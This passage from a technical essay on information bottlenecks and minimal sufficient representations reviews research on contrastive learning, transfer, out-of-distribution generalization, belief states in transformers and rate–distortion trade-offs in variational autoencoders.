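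A bottleneck can still drop length if length is a weak enough clue to the preference. Suppose annotators prefer the longer answer in 60 percent of comparisons and the answer with fewer factual errors in 80 percent. By the formula from the three-bit example, one bit of information about length gives at most (1 − 2 × 0.4)² = 0.04 bits about the preference, and one bit about errors gives at most 0.36. If we consider each clue separately, a penalty weight between 0.04 and 0.36 removes length and keeps factual accuracy. But if annotators seldom check facts, and so prefer the more accurate answer only 60 percent of the time, the same penalty removes accuracy too.

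## Experiments that reuse a representation on new tasks or data

Engineers often train an encoder on a large dataset, freeze it, and fit small classifiers on top for tasks they did not anticipate during training. These later tasks may need information that was superfluous for the original one.

Suppose the input consists of two independent fair bits, A and B, and the training task is to report A. The minimal sufficient representation is A alone. A new classifier trained on this representation to predict B will be right half the time, however many labeled examples it gets, because I(Z;B) = 0. A copy of the input would hold one more bit and make the new task trivial. No value of β makes the representation keep B, since B never helps to predict A.

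Tasks that depend on both bits can fail too. Knowing A gives no information about A XOR B. It gives 0.311 of the 0.811 bits in A AND B, which is 1 only if both bits are 1. But a classifier given only A can still reach at most 75 percent accuracy on A AND B, the same as always guessing 0.

The loss is permanent only if the encoder stays frozen. Someone who still has the original inputs can recover B by fine-tuning the encoder, which means training all its weights further on the new task.

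### What the two views share

Contrastive learning trains an encoder without labels. It makes two views of each image, for example by randomly cropping and recoloring it twice, and trains the encoder to give similar codes to views of the same image and different codes to views of different images. The second view acts as the label for the first, so a minimal sufficient representation keeps only the information the two views share.

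In *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020) tested this on videos of a handwritten digit moving across a background photograph. One view was a sequence of frames, and the other was a single image that matched a later frame only in the factors they chose. They froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier for each task. Guessing among ten digits or ten kinds of background gives an error of about 90 percent.

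| What the views shared | Digit error | Background error | Position error in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 4.0 |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 |

The first two rows are close to the two-bit example. The last row shows a different problem, which is that training may not keep all the information the views share. The views shared the digit, its position and the background, but the encoder learned little except the background. Tian and colleagues suggest that the background was enough to match the views, so the encoder used it as a shortcut.

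Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, calculate how much a minimal representation loses. Let v₁ and v₂ be the views, Z the minimal sufficient representation of v₁, and T the answer to a later task. Their theorem is

I(v₁;T) − I(Z;T) = I(v₁;T|v₂).

The right-hand side is the information about T that the first view adds to the second. If v₁ is the pair (A, B), v₂ shares only A, and the later task is to predict B, the shortfall is 1 bit.

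The proof divides the information that v₁ has about T into a part shared with v₂ and an unshared part. Every sufficient representation keeps the shared part. Wang and colleagues assume that the minimal sufficient representation has no information about v₁ beyond what v₂ provides, so it loses the unshared part.

Noise can make that assumption false, as in the three-bit example, where every sufficient representation had to keep some superfluous information. In such cases I(v₁;T|v₂) is only an upper bound on the shortfall. The proof also assumes that v₂ adds nothing about T once v₁ is known, a condition the paper doesn't state. Both assumptions are reasonable idealizations for two crops of one photograph.

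Wang and colleagues also argue that the minimal representation leads to more errors, but for classification they only compare upper bounds on the error, which doesn't show which error is larger. A simpler argument is that, by Lehmann and Scheffe's definition, one can compute the minimal representation from any other sufficient one, so an ideal predictor does at least as well with the other representation as with the minimal one. With few labeled examples, a real predictor may still do worse with the non-minimal one, because it has to learn what to ignore.

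### Adding information back

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy that is the reverse of a bottleneck. They add a term to the training objective, weighted by λ, that rewards retaining information about the input. One version trains a second network to reconstruct the image from its code. The other adds noise to the codes, and training pushes them apart so that they remain distinguishable.

They tried both with three methods of learning from pairs of views: SimCLR, BYOL and Barlow Twins. The table shows the accuracy of linear classifiers on frozen encoders trained on CIFAR-10, before and after adding reconstruction.

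| Method | CIFAR-10 | Textures | Flowers | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 85.8 → 85.8 | 29.5 → 33.7 | 42.8 → 54.2 | 92.4 → 95.8 |
| BYOL | 85.6 → 85.8 | 31.2 → 34.7 | 40.9 → 48.8 | 92.2 → 94.2 |
| Barlow Twins | 86.9 → 86.9 | 28.6 → 29.0 | 35.9 → 38.9 | 88.5 → 90.9 |

Accuracy hardly changed on the original dataset and rose on all the others, as the theorem would suggest. Training SimCLR longer, up to 600 epochs, lowered its average accuracy on the other datasets, but the extra term largely offset this drop. The gains were smaller for an encoder trained on ImageNet, whose accuracy on flowers rose only from 93.5 to 94.5 percent.

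The same idea helped a network trained with ordinary labels. Pushing the codes apart raised accuracy on flowers from 46.1 to 53.2 percent and left accuracy on CIFAR-10 almost unchanged. Reconstruction was less reliable here and slightly lowered accuracy on textures.

Wang and colleagues assume that a larger λ raises I(X;Z), but they did not measure it. The information that a linear classifier can use clearly increased. Accuracy fell again when λ was too large, which they attribute to irrelevant detail.

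### The case for sharing less

Tian and colleagues recommend the opposite. Under their InfoMin principle, good views share all the information the task needs and as little else as possible. If the views share too little, the encoder misses relevant information. Sharing too much makes it also learn irrelevant detail, which can make the later classifier generalize worse.

"What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?" varied in several ways how much information two views of the same data share, and usually found the best transfer at an intermediate amount. In one experiment, the views were two patches of a high-resolution photograph. As the offset between the patches grew from 64 to 384 pixels in each direction, the estimated shared information fell, while accuracy on later tasks rose and then fell, peaking at 128 pixels. Accuracy followed a similar pattern as cropping and recoloring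 became stronger. The paper also tested a set of augmentations based on its principle that views should share only the information the task needs. These reached 73.0 percent on ImageNet with a linear classifier, compared with 69.3 percent for SimCLR, though the two methods also differed in other ways.

The principle assumes that the designer knows the task. Tian and colleagues tested what happens without that knowledge. They trained a network to recolor images reversibly so that the resulting color channels, used as views, shared as little information as possible. When the images started in a color space that separates brightness from color, recoloring lowered accuracy from 86.6 to 84.3 percent. Accuracy was 87.0 percent when the network was also trained on 5,000 labeled images to learn what to preserve. The labels made a larger difference when the images started in ordinary red, green and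 blue channels. Recoloring then raised accuracy from 81.5 to 82.4 percent without labels and to 86.0 percent with them.

These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues. Both groups found that accuracy peaks at an intermediate amount of information, and where the peak lies depends on the later task.

### When the task stays the same but the data change

Discarding information is easier to justify when the data change but the task stays the same. A classifier that relies on grass to recognize cows, as in the earlier example, may fail on the new data. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) works out when a bottleneck prevents this failure.

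In the simplest example, one feature, such as the animal's shape, determines the label. A second feature, such as the background, matches the shape in most training images, say 90 percent. Suppose both features are 0 or 1, and a classifier labels an image "cow" if shape + 0.5 × background is at least 0.75, and "camel" otherwise. It makes no training errors because the shape always outweighs the background. But if a new photograph of a cow has a background value of −1, its score is only 0.5 and the classifier labels it "camel".

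Keeping both features takes 1.469 bits. Keeping either one alone takes 1 bit, but only the shape allows perfect accuracy, since predictions from the background are wrong 10 percent of the time. A bottleneck that requires perfect accuracy therefore keeps only the shape.

A bottleneck can also select the wrong feature. Suppose the label is the XOR of two stable features, with 20 percent of labels flipped, and the background is a copy of the final label with 10 percent flipped. The XOR provides 0.278 bits of information about the label and the background provides 0.531, and each takes 1 bit to encode. A representation limited to 1 bit should therefore keep the background, although its link to the label may disappear in the next dataset.

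The remedy for this second case is to train on data from several environments and keep only features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the right method depends on whether these stable features contain all the information the input has about the label. If they do, a bottleneck solves linear classification even when the background takes values never seen in training, while ordinary training and the invariance requirement alone both fail. For linear regression, the researchers prove that if the stable features lack some of this information, a bottleneck alone fails and invariance is necessary. If the stable features themselves can move outside the range seen in training, no method can guarantee success at linear classification.

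The table shows test errors on two kinds of synthetic problem, where guessing gives about 50 percent.

| Training method | Stable features sufficient, 3 environments | Stable features sufficient, 6 environments | Stable features insufficient, 6 environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42% | 37% | 33% |
| Bottleneck | 0% | 2% | 26% |
| Invariance | 45% | 46% | 14% |
| Both | 0% | 43% | 19% |

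The results mostly fit the theory, except that combining the two methods failed on the first problem with six environments. In practice, Ahuja and colleagues penalize the variance of the classifier's output instead of its entropy, so the experiments test a form of geometric compression.

The penalty also speeds up learning. In the example with shape and background, ordinary training eventually stops using the background, but very slowly. In a calculation for one setting, the background's weight is less than 0.1 percent of the shape's weight with the penalty, and at least 9 percent without it at the same point in training.

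### Tight clusters and transfer

Geometric compression can also make a representation harder to reuse. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained eight residual networks on ImageNet with each of nine objectives. They measured class separation on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means all images of a class have representations pointing in the same direction. They then froze the networks and trained linear classifiers on eight other datasets.

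| Training objective | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Accuracy on food | Accuracy on cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard log loss | 77.0% | 0.35 | 74.6% | 60.3% |
| Cosine softmax, which uses only directions | 77.9% | 0.64 | 62.0% | 36.7% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 39.8% | 15.3% |

The standard loss gave the lowest accuracy on ImageNet but transferred best to most datasets. Across the nine objectives, class separation had a rank correlation of −0.93 with average transfer accuracy.

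The nine objectives differ in many ways, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied only the temperature of the cosine loss. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 tightened the classes, increasing class separation from 0.56 to 0.77. ImageNet accuracy stayed at 77.6 percent, but accuracy on the new task of classifying cars fell from 45.1 to 25.7 percent.

Slightly more separation did help on pet breeds, but 25 of the 37 breeds in that dataset are also ImageNet classes, so the new task largely repeated the original one. When Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned the networks, nearly all the differences between the losses disappeared. The standard and cosine losses, for example, both reached 91.3 percent accuracy on cars. The choice of loss had mainly affected the last few layers, which fine-tuning changes heavily, so the earlier layers still held the information useful for the new tasks.

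Clusters can be tight in one direction and loose in others, though. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, measure only the spread along the line between two class centers, since spread at right angles to it can't move a point toward the other class. For classes i and j, the measure is

(variance of class i along that line) / (distance between the centers)².

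They prove that if a classifier assigns each input to the nearest class center, and the centers are known accurately, the error for two classes is at most four times the average of this ratio over the classes. Suppose the centers are 10 units apart and each class has a standard deviation of 1 along the line between them. The ratio is 0.01, so the error is at most 4 percent. If each class also varies in ten perpendicular directions, with a standard deviation of 3 in each, its total variance is 91 times as large, but the limit is still 4 percent.

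The total spread does matter when labels are scarce, because it makes the estimated centers less accurate. For normally distributed clusters with these numbers, the full bound drops below 50 percent, the error rate of random guessing, only once there are about 70 labeled examples per class.

Luthra and colleagues trained networks without labels for 1,000 epochs, using four methods including SimCLR. The directional measure fell from 0.5–2 to about 0.03–0.13, while the total spread fell only modestly and sometimes rose for a while.

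They also prove that if two tasks are independent and both have little spread along their own lines, those lines must be nearly perpendicular. The two-bit example shows why. If a representation stores A on the horizontal axis and B on the vertical one, its points form the corners of a square. Inputs with the same A differ only vertically, which leaves predictions of A unaffected and allows perfect predictions of B. If both bits shared one axis, variation in B would spread inputs with the same A along that axis. In synthetic images that varied independently in color, background, shape and size, the lines for different factors became nearly perpendicular during training.

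A representation can therefore be tightly organized for one task without losing the information needed for another. But the measure requires labels for each task, so a designer can't use it to preserve information for tasks that nobody has thought of.

Ordinary training may also erase less than a network's outputs suggest. *Heads Collapse, Features Stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) trained networks on one task after another. The networks' answers on old tasks became much worse, but new linear classifiers trained on the frozen features often still did well on those tasks. Continuing to train on a small sample of old examples preserved the features, but far more examples were needed to preserve the answers.

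Lanzillotta and colleagues predict that when a network trains without old examples, the average representations of old classes shrink late in training, multiplied at each step by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ here is the weight decay strength. With a learning rate of 0.01 and weight decay of 0.0005, they would take about 139,000 steps to halve. Networks can therefore keep superfluous information for a long time, much as Sevetlidis's networks kept information about species after training only on families.

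### Recognizing inputs from outside the training domain

A deployed classifier may also need to detect when an input doesn't belong to any class it was trained on. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue that training on a single domain, such as images of colon tissue, removes the information needed to do this. Every training image shows tissue, so features that distinguish tissue from other images don't help tell the classes apart.

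They divide the input into class features, which determine the label, and domain features, which are independent of the class features. Their theorem is that if Z is sufficient and minimizes the bottleneck objective, then I(domain features; Z) = 0. They present this as the first theoretical explanation of the problem, but it follows from Achille and Soatto's result that a minimal sufficient representation is invariant to every nuisance when the input determines the label.

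The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training, which doesn't minimize I(X;Z), has this effect. The theorem also concerns information on the training distribution, which doesn't determine how a network represents images outside that distribution, such as a chest X-ray or a street sign.

To test the idea, Yang and colleagues assembled 11 single-domain datasets, including satellite images, rocks, food and diseased leaves. They held out a third of the classes in each and trained on the rest. They then tested whether detectors could flag both the held-out classes and images from other collections, such as handwritten digits and chest X-rays. They measured the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95 percent, so a perfect detector scores 0 and guessing scores about 95.

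The clearest comparison uses DINOv2, an image network that other researchers had trained without labels on a broad collection of images. The detector measures how far an image's representation is from those of the nearest training images. The figures are averages that exclude the rock dataset.

| Representation | Held-out classes | Images from other domains |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 before fine-tuning | 79.7 | 0.9 |
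| DINOv2 after fine-tuning on one domain | 61.9 | 25.4 |
| After fine-tuning, with a domain filter | 65.2 | 3.2 |

Fine-tuning made the network better at detecting new classes within its domain but much worse at detecting images from outside it. The domain filter adds a check that uses the original DINOv2. It rejects any image that is farther from the training images than 99 percent of them are from one another, and passes the rest to the fine-tuned network's detector. The filter worked poorly on rocks because outliers, such as a photograph of a marble countertop, made the threshold too lenient.

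Other results suggest that the representations often still contained the domain information. On kidney tissue, a detector based on a fine-tuned residual network's confidence had a false positive rate of 76.6 percent for foreign images, while one based on distances between features inside the same kind of network had a rate of 3.8 percent. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure the information directly, and that a detector can fail even when the representation has plenty of it. Their abstract gives a rate of 53 percent for digits shown to the colon classifier, but this is the average over all the foreign collections, and the rate for digits alone was 38.2 percent.

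### What a designer needs to know before discarding information

A designer who has a complete list of future tasks can extend the grouping rule from statistics by merging two inputs only if they imply the same probabilities for every task on the list. Each independent task adds to the information the representation must keep, so a long enough list leaves little to discard. For example, a representation that must contain the answers to 20 independent yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to be yes or no, needs 20 bits.

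If the list is uncertain, the designer can weight each task by the probability that someone will need it. In the two-bit example, suppose a later task will require B with probability r. With β on the prediction term, keeping B adds 1 bit to the loss and subtracts βr, so it is worthwhile when r exceeds 1/β, or 20 percent at β = 5. Nobody can list the possible tasks for a general-purpose encoder or estimate their probabilities.

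For changes in the data, the designer instead has to know that the stable features contain all the input's information about the label, and that these features will stay within a familiar range in new data. The first condition is often plausible for images, because people who label photographs usually base the label on the object itself. It is less plausible for records such as patient outcomes, where no single set of features determines the label.

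A fixed task with well-understood inputs, such as reading postal codes, may meet these conditions if a separate check catches inputs that don't belong to the task. When many people will reuse an encoder, it is safer to compress in the small classifier built for each task. If a classifier discards too much, its owner can train another from the same encoder.

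## Experiments where the minimal sufficient statistic is known

Nobody can calculate the minimal sufficient representation for photographs or ordinary text, so researchers can't check whether a network has found it. They can check when the data comes from an artificial source whose rules they know. The 12-bit task from 2017 used such data, but most experiments on it measured how many bits each layer kept, not whether the network grouped the right inputs together. Experiments with artificial sequences test the grouping.

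### Causal states and belief states

In sequence prediction, X is everything observed so far and Y is the whole future. The grouping rule from statistics puts two pasts in the same group exactly when they give the same probabilities for every possible future. Shalizi and Crutchfield call these groups causal states and prove in *Computational Mechanics* (2001) that they are the unique minimal sufficient statistic for predicting the future.

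Many experiments use a hidden Markov model, a source that moves at random among hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer who knows the rules but sees only the tokens can track a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far.

For example, suppose a source has two hidden states, A and B. It emits a 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B, and otherwise emits a 0. After each token, it switches state with probability 0.1. An observer who starts with a belief of 0.5 in each state and sees a 1 updates as follows:

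1. Multiply each belief by the probability of a 1 in that state, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for A and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for B.
2. Divide by the total, 0.5, to get 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B.
3. Allow for a switch, so that the belief in A becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

The next token is then a 1 with probability 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644. A second 1 would raise the belief in A to about 0.84, and a 0 would lower it to about 0.43. Unlike in the coin example, the order of the tokens matters, since a 0 followed by a 1 gives a belief in A of 0.57 instead of 0.43.

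The belief state is sufficient because it determines the probabilities of all futures. It reduces a history of any length to one number when there are two hidden states, and to m − 1 numbers when there are m. Different pasts generally lead to different beliefs, so it doesn't sort pasts into a few groups.

*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) notes that a belief state is minimal only if the hidden Markov model has no redundancy. If state A were split into two copies that behave identically, the belief state could also record how A's probability is divided between them, which doesn't help predict the future.

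### Belief states in transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next token produced by such sources. The networks had four layers, used vectors of 64 numbers and read up to ten tokens. One source, called Mess3, has three hidden states. A belief about which state it is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty, and the beliefs that Mess3 can produce form a fractal.

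The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's final vectors to the correct belief states. The mapped points reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The map was about as accurate when they fitted it on 20 percent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the map sent every point to the center of the triangle, so the regression alone did not create the pattern.

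In Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the belief state, so the network might have represented only those probabilities. A second source emits two random bits and then their XOR. Many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token probabilities. For this source, the distances between the network's representations matched the distances between the true belief states with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the distances between next-token probabilities.

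A simpler source shows why a network trained only to predict the next token might keep more information than that prediction requires. Suppose the source repeats a cycle of 0, 1 and a random bit, and an observer starts at an unknown point in the cycle. After seeing 0 and then 1, the observer knows that the random bit comes next. After seeing 1 and then 0, the observer can't tell whether the next token is the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases, the next token is 1 with probability 0.5. But the token after that is certain to be 0 in the first case, and is 1 with probability 0.75 in the second. A network that represented both pasts the same way would lose information it needs one step later.

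This argument is strongest for recurrent networks, which carry a single state forward from token to token, whereas a transformer can look back at earlier tokens. In the XOR experiment, no single layer contained the full belief state, and Shai and colleagues recovered it only by combining all the layers. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the XOR task without representing beliefs linearly. The task therefore does not require the linear form, which comes from training.

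*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for belief states in six open language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt was a sequence of 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov models, most of them designed for the study. Linear maps from the best layer predicted the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, but R² was very low when the belief states were shuffled.

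Balcells and colleagues also changed the models' vectors to match a different belief state, and the predictions moved toward the ones the new belief implied. This is better evidence than a linear fit, because it suggests that the models use the information. But they acknowledge that the change might have worked only through the part of the belief that determines the next token. The high R² values also call for some caution. For three of the four families of sources, the maps still did surprisingly well on sequences in which each token depended on at most the one before it. The model they discuss most typically predicted only about as accurately as a rule that uses the last three to five tokens.

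### Did the networks discard the rest?

A linear map can show that belief states are present, but it would fit just as well if the vectors also contained a complete list of past tokens. It can even find information that a network doesn't use. For *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained transformers on random games of Othello, in which players capture pieces by flipping them to their own color. In one variant without flipping, the color of a piece follows from its square. A linear map recovered the colors perfectly, even from an untrained network. But changing a color in the trained network's vectors had almost no effect on its predicted moves, whereas the same kind of edit worked well in ordinary Othello. Predicting moves in the variant never requires separate information about color, so color is not part of the causal state.

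The causal state also depends on which futures a network has to predict. In a simulated world of moving discs, Brodjian and colleagues made one network predict each new frame from a viewpoint that it received only after forming its representation. The representation therefore had to support predictions from every possible viewpoint. Edits to the discs' positions worked better in this network, scoring 0.55 instead of 0.21 on a scale from −1 (no effect) to 1 (the intended effect).

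Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, examined everything that varied strongly in the network's vectors, whether or not it matched the belief states. Their source ran five independent processes at once and combined the outputs into a single token. Separate beliefs about each process take two numbers each, or ten in all, while a single belief over all 243 combinations of their states takes 242. Accounting for 95 percent of the variance in the vectors took about 100 dimensions at the start of training and 11 by the end.

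This suggests that the network represented little besides the beliefs, although the remaining 5 percent of the variance could hold a lot of information. The result is not evidence about mutual information, because the ten numbers determine the 242 and vice versa. When Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones, the ten-number code was no longer sufficient. The networks' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions early in training, and with enough noise they later expanded, which improved the predictions. This order is the reverse of the one in the 2017 theory, where fitting comes before compression.

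The most direct evidence that networks discard unneeded information comes from a task with only two causal states. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained recurrent networks to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. The training data contained every sequence of up to ten bits. At first, a network gave each sequence its own state. Once the training error reached zero, states began to merge, and the network soon gave correct answers for sequences of up to 10,000 bits. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged had identical future outputs.

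In this case, compression does explain generalization. Once enough states have merged, every further bit leads to a state that the network already has, so its behavior is fixed for sequences of any length. If the training data include all sequences up to a certain length, correct answers on them guarantee correct answers on sequences of every length. The trained networks generalized perfectly even though they kept many more states than the minimum of two. Merging required small initial weights and enough data, and van Rossem and Saxe found no clear merging in the hidden layer of a transformer trained on modular subtraction.

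Transformers may have less reason to merge pasts because they can return to earlier tokens. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a second training objective, in which a small network predicts the transformer's next final vector from its current one and the next token. They prove that a transformer that meets both objectives perfectly has a belief state in each final vector, and they report more compact representations in practice. Their definition of a belief state requires sufficiency but not minimality. A vector that listed the entire past would also satisfy the theorem, since adding the next token to the list produces the next vector.

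*Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model* (2026) compares an eight-state representation with the minimal four-state one. The smaller representation holds 23 percent less information about the past but predicts equally well. The paper's test of sufficiency, which checks whether adding the previous state improves predictions, gives both representations essentially the same result.

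### Compression and distinction tests

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses only a model's outputs to test how it groups past sequences. The sequences come from sources with fixed rules, such as board games and street maps, where the current state determines which moves are legal.

The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model identifies the continuations that are legal after one but not the other. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives every token in it a probability above 1 percent.

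Checking only whether a program's next move is legal can miss serious failures. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, still makes a legal next move in more than 99 percent of states, because a move is illegal only when the column is full.

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on driving directions between intersections in Manhattan, using the start and end points of real taxi rides. One set of directions followed the shortest routes, a second followed the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third followed random walks. They also tested the models with detours, replacing some of each model's turns with random legal ones.

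| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 97% |

The compression score is the share of equivalent pairs that the model treated alike. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that were correct, and recall is the share of the true distinctions that it made. Without detours, at least 96 percent of each model's routes were valid, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection more than 90 percent of the time. The failures would therefore have been hard to detect with the usual tests.

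Some of the low scores reflect the training data. A model that sees only shortest routes has no examples of many legal turns. When street lengths are altered, earlier turns contain clues about which streets became longer, so two routes to the same corner can imply different probabilities for the next turn. The state that determines which turns are legal then differs from the causal state of the training data.

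The model trained on random walks distinguished different states almost perfectly but treated equivalent routes alike only half the time, and it still handled detours well. Across the three models, failing to distinguish states seems to have hurt performance far more than failing to merge equivalent routes, though three models are too few to establish a rule.

In Othello, a model trained on championship games did badly on both tests, while one trained on synthetic games did well on both. Vafa and colleagues also gave eight language models puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 for compression. The best compression score was 0.53, from a Qwen 1.5 model. These models are old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

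The compression test can't detect excess information in a network. A network that stored its entire past and worked out the correct continuations from it would pass both tests, as would the parity networks with their redundant states.

### The functional information bottleneck

*When sufficiency is insufficient* tests whether a network's internal representation contains excess information. It responds to an earlier experiment in which a network learned to combine two noisy cues about the same quantity. Researchers froze its hidden layer and built it into a larger network that received a third cue. The larger network combined all three cues optimally, but a hidden layer that merely copies the first two cues does just as well, since the raw input is always sufficient. The result therefore doesn't establish, as it seemed to, that the frozen layer represented the posterior, meaning the probability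 of each possible value given those two cues.

The functional information bottleneck trains two decoders on the hidden layer of an already trained network, one to recover the posterior and the other to recover the original input. If the hidden layer is a minimal sufficient representation of the posterior, the decoders should recover the posterior well but the input poorly. Two reference networks provide a scale for the results. One is a "copycat" that copies its input, and the other has a hidden layer that encodes only the exact posterior.

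In the first two tasks, the inputs were the activities of two groups of 50 simulated neurons, and the strength of their responses varied from trial to trial. The networks had to estimate either one quantity that drove both groups or the sum of two quantities that each drove one group. The first decoder recovered the posterior fairly well from the networks' hidden layers. But the second decoder generally recovered the inputs from those layers about as well as it did from the copycat, so the networks had rearranged their inputs without discarding much.

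In the third task, recurrent networks with 13 hidden neurons tracked a changing quantity through 40 noisy measurements. They discarded some information about old measurements, but less than the ideal method does. The decoder recovered the posterior less well from these networks than from either reference network, and both results worsened during training. Reducing the hidden layer to five neurons did not produce a minimal representation either. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes belief states as "universally found in linear form" in recurrent networks and transformers, which now looks too strong.

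The difference may come from the training objective. These networks were trained with squared error to give a single estimate, which requires only the expected value, while the networks that predicted tokens had to output probabilities. This could explain why the posterior was hard to recover, but not why the networks kept so much of their input, since neither objective requires it. A simpler explanation in the first two tasks is that the hidden layers had 200 neurons for 100 inputs, with no noise or penalty to encourage compression.

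*When sufficiency is insufficient* also defines a weaker standard, under which a network may keep extra information as long as a linear map can extract the posterior. The linear fits to belief states in transformers are evidence that those networks meet it. The networks trained on noisy cues and measurements did not consistently meet even this standard. When they estimated a sum, training barely changed the gap between linear and nonlinear decoders.

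The test is better at detecting excess information than at proving minimality. A decoder can recover the input only if the information is there, but when it fails, a more powerful decoder might still succeed.

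## Compressed codes in generative models

A generative model learns to produce new images, sounds or text like those in its training data. Many such models contain an autoencoder, whose code must hold enough information to rebuild the input. The target Y is then the input X itself, so a sufficient representation must keep all the information in X, and the minimal sufficient one is a lossless encoding of X. Any further compression makes the reconstruction less accurate, and the designer has to decide which details to give up.

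### Rate plus distortion

The variational autoencoder (VAE) is a standard way to learn a compressed code. Its encoder maps each input x to a distribution over codes, e(z|x), and its decoder maps each code z to a distribution over inputs, d(x|z). A third distribution, m(z), describes which codes to expect before seeing any input. To generate a new example, one draws a code from m(z) and decodes it.

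Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, write the training loss as D + R, the sum of a distortion and a rate:

D = average of −log d(x|z)

R = average of KL(e(z|x) ‖ m(z))

The rate R is the average number of bits needed to send the code, and the distortion D is the average number needed to describe the input to someone who already has the code. R is an upper bound on I(X;Z), the same bound that the variational information bottleneck penalizes. If H(X) is the entropy of the data, then H(X) − D is a lower bound on I(X;Z), so D + R can't be less than H(X).

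A β-VAE minimizes D + βR instead. Here β is the price of a bit of rate in bits of distortion, so a larger β means more compression. The earlier example with three independent fair bits shows what changing the price does when the encoder and decoder are ideal:

| Code | Rate | Distortion | Loss at β = 0.5 | Loss at β = 1 | Loss at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A alone | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
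| A, B and C | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |

At β = 1, the setting of an ordinary VAE, all three codes score equally. At any other β, one of the extremes scores best, so A alone is never the sole best code. Kolchinsky and colleagues found the same problem when the input fully determines the label, a condition that always holds when a model reconstructs its own input.

Real networks are not ideal, so changing β does move them between the extremes. Alemi and colleagues trained 12 designs on black-and-white handwritten digits, for a total of 209 runs. The table shows results for one design with a powerful decoder, which draws an image pixel by pixel and can use the pixels it has already drawn. The figures are in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

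| β | Rate | Distortion | D + R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 | Nearly perfect copies, but poor new images |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128 | Copies keep the digit and its style |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | Copies keep the digit and stroke width |
| 1.1 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | Copies have nothing to do with the input |

The last two networks have almost the same D + R, and both generate good new digits. But the network at β = 1.1 doesn't use its code, and when given an 8 it returned a 3. The rate is an upper bound on the information the code contains about the image, so this network's low rate means that its code contains almost none. It can still generate good digits because the decoder has learned their whole distribution without the code.

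In a simpler experiment, the data came from a hidden binary variable plus noise and were known to contain 0.5 nats of information about that variable. An ordinary VAE reproduced the distribution of the data perfectly, but its code kept only 0.0002 nats. When Alemi and colleagues trained the same model to minimize distortion at a rate of 0.5, it kept 0.4999 nats and its codes formed two clusters that closely matched the hidden variable. This required knowing the right rate in advance, though they think a reasonable rate is usually not hard to guess.

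They recommend reporting rate and distortion separately, since the sum can't distinguish a useful code from an empty one.

### Two-stage image generators

Most current image generators use a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data. It generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps. Running all these steps on pixels takes a lot of computation, so developers usually train an autoencoder first, freeze it, and then train the diffusion model on its codes. The decoder turns each newly generated code into an image.

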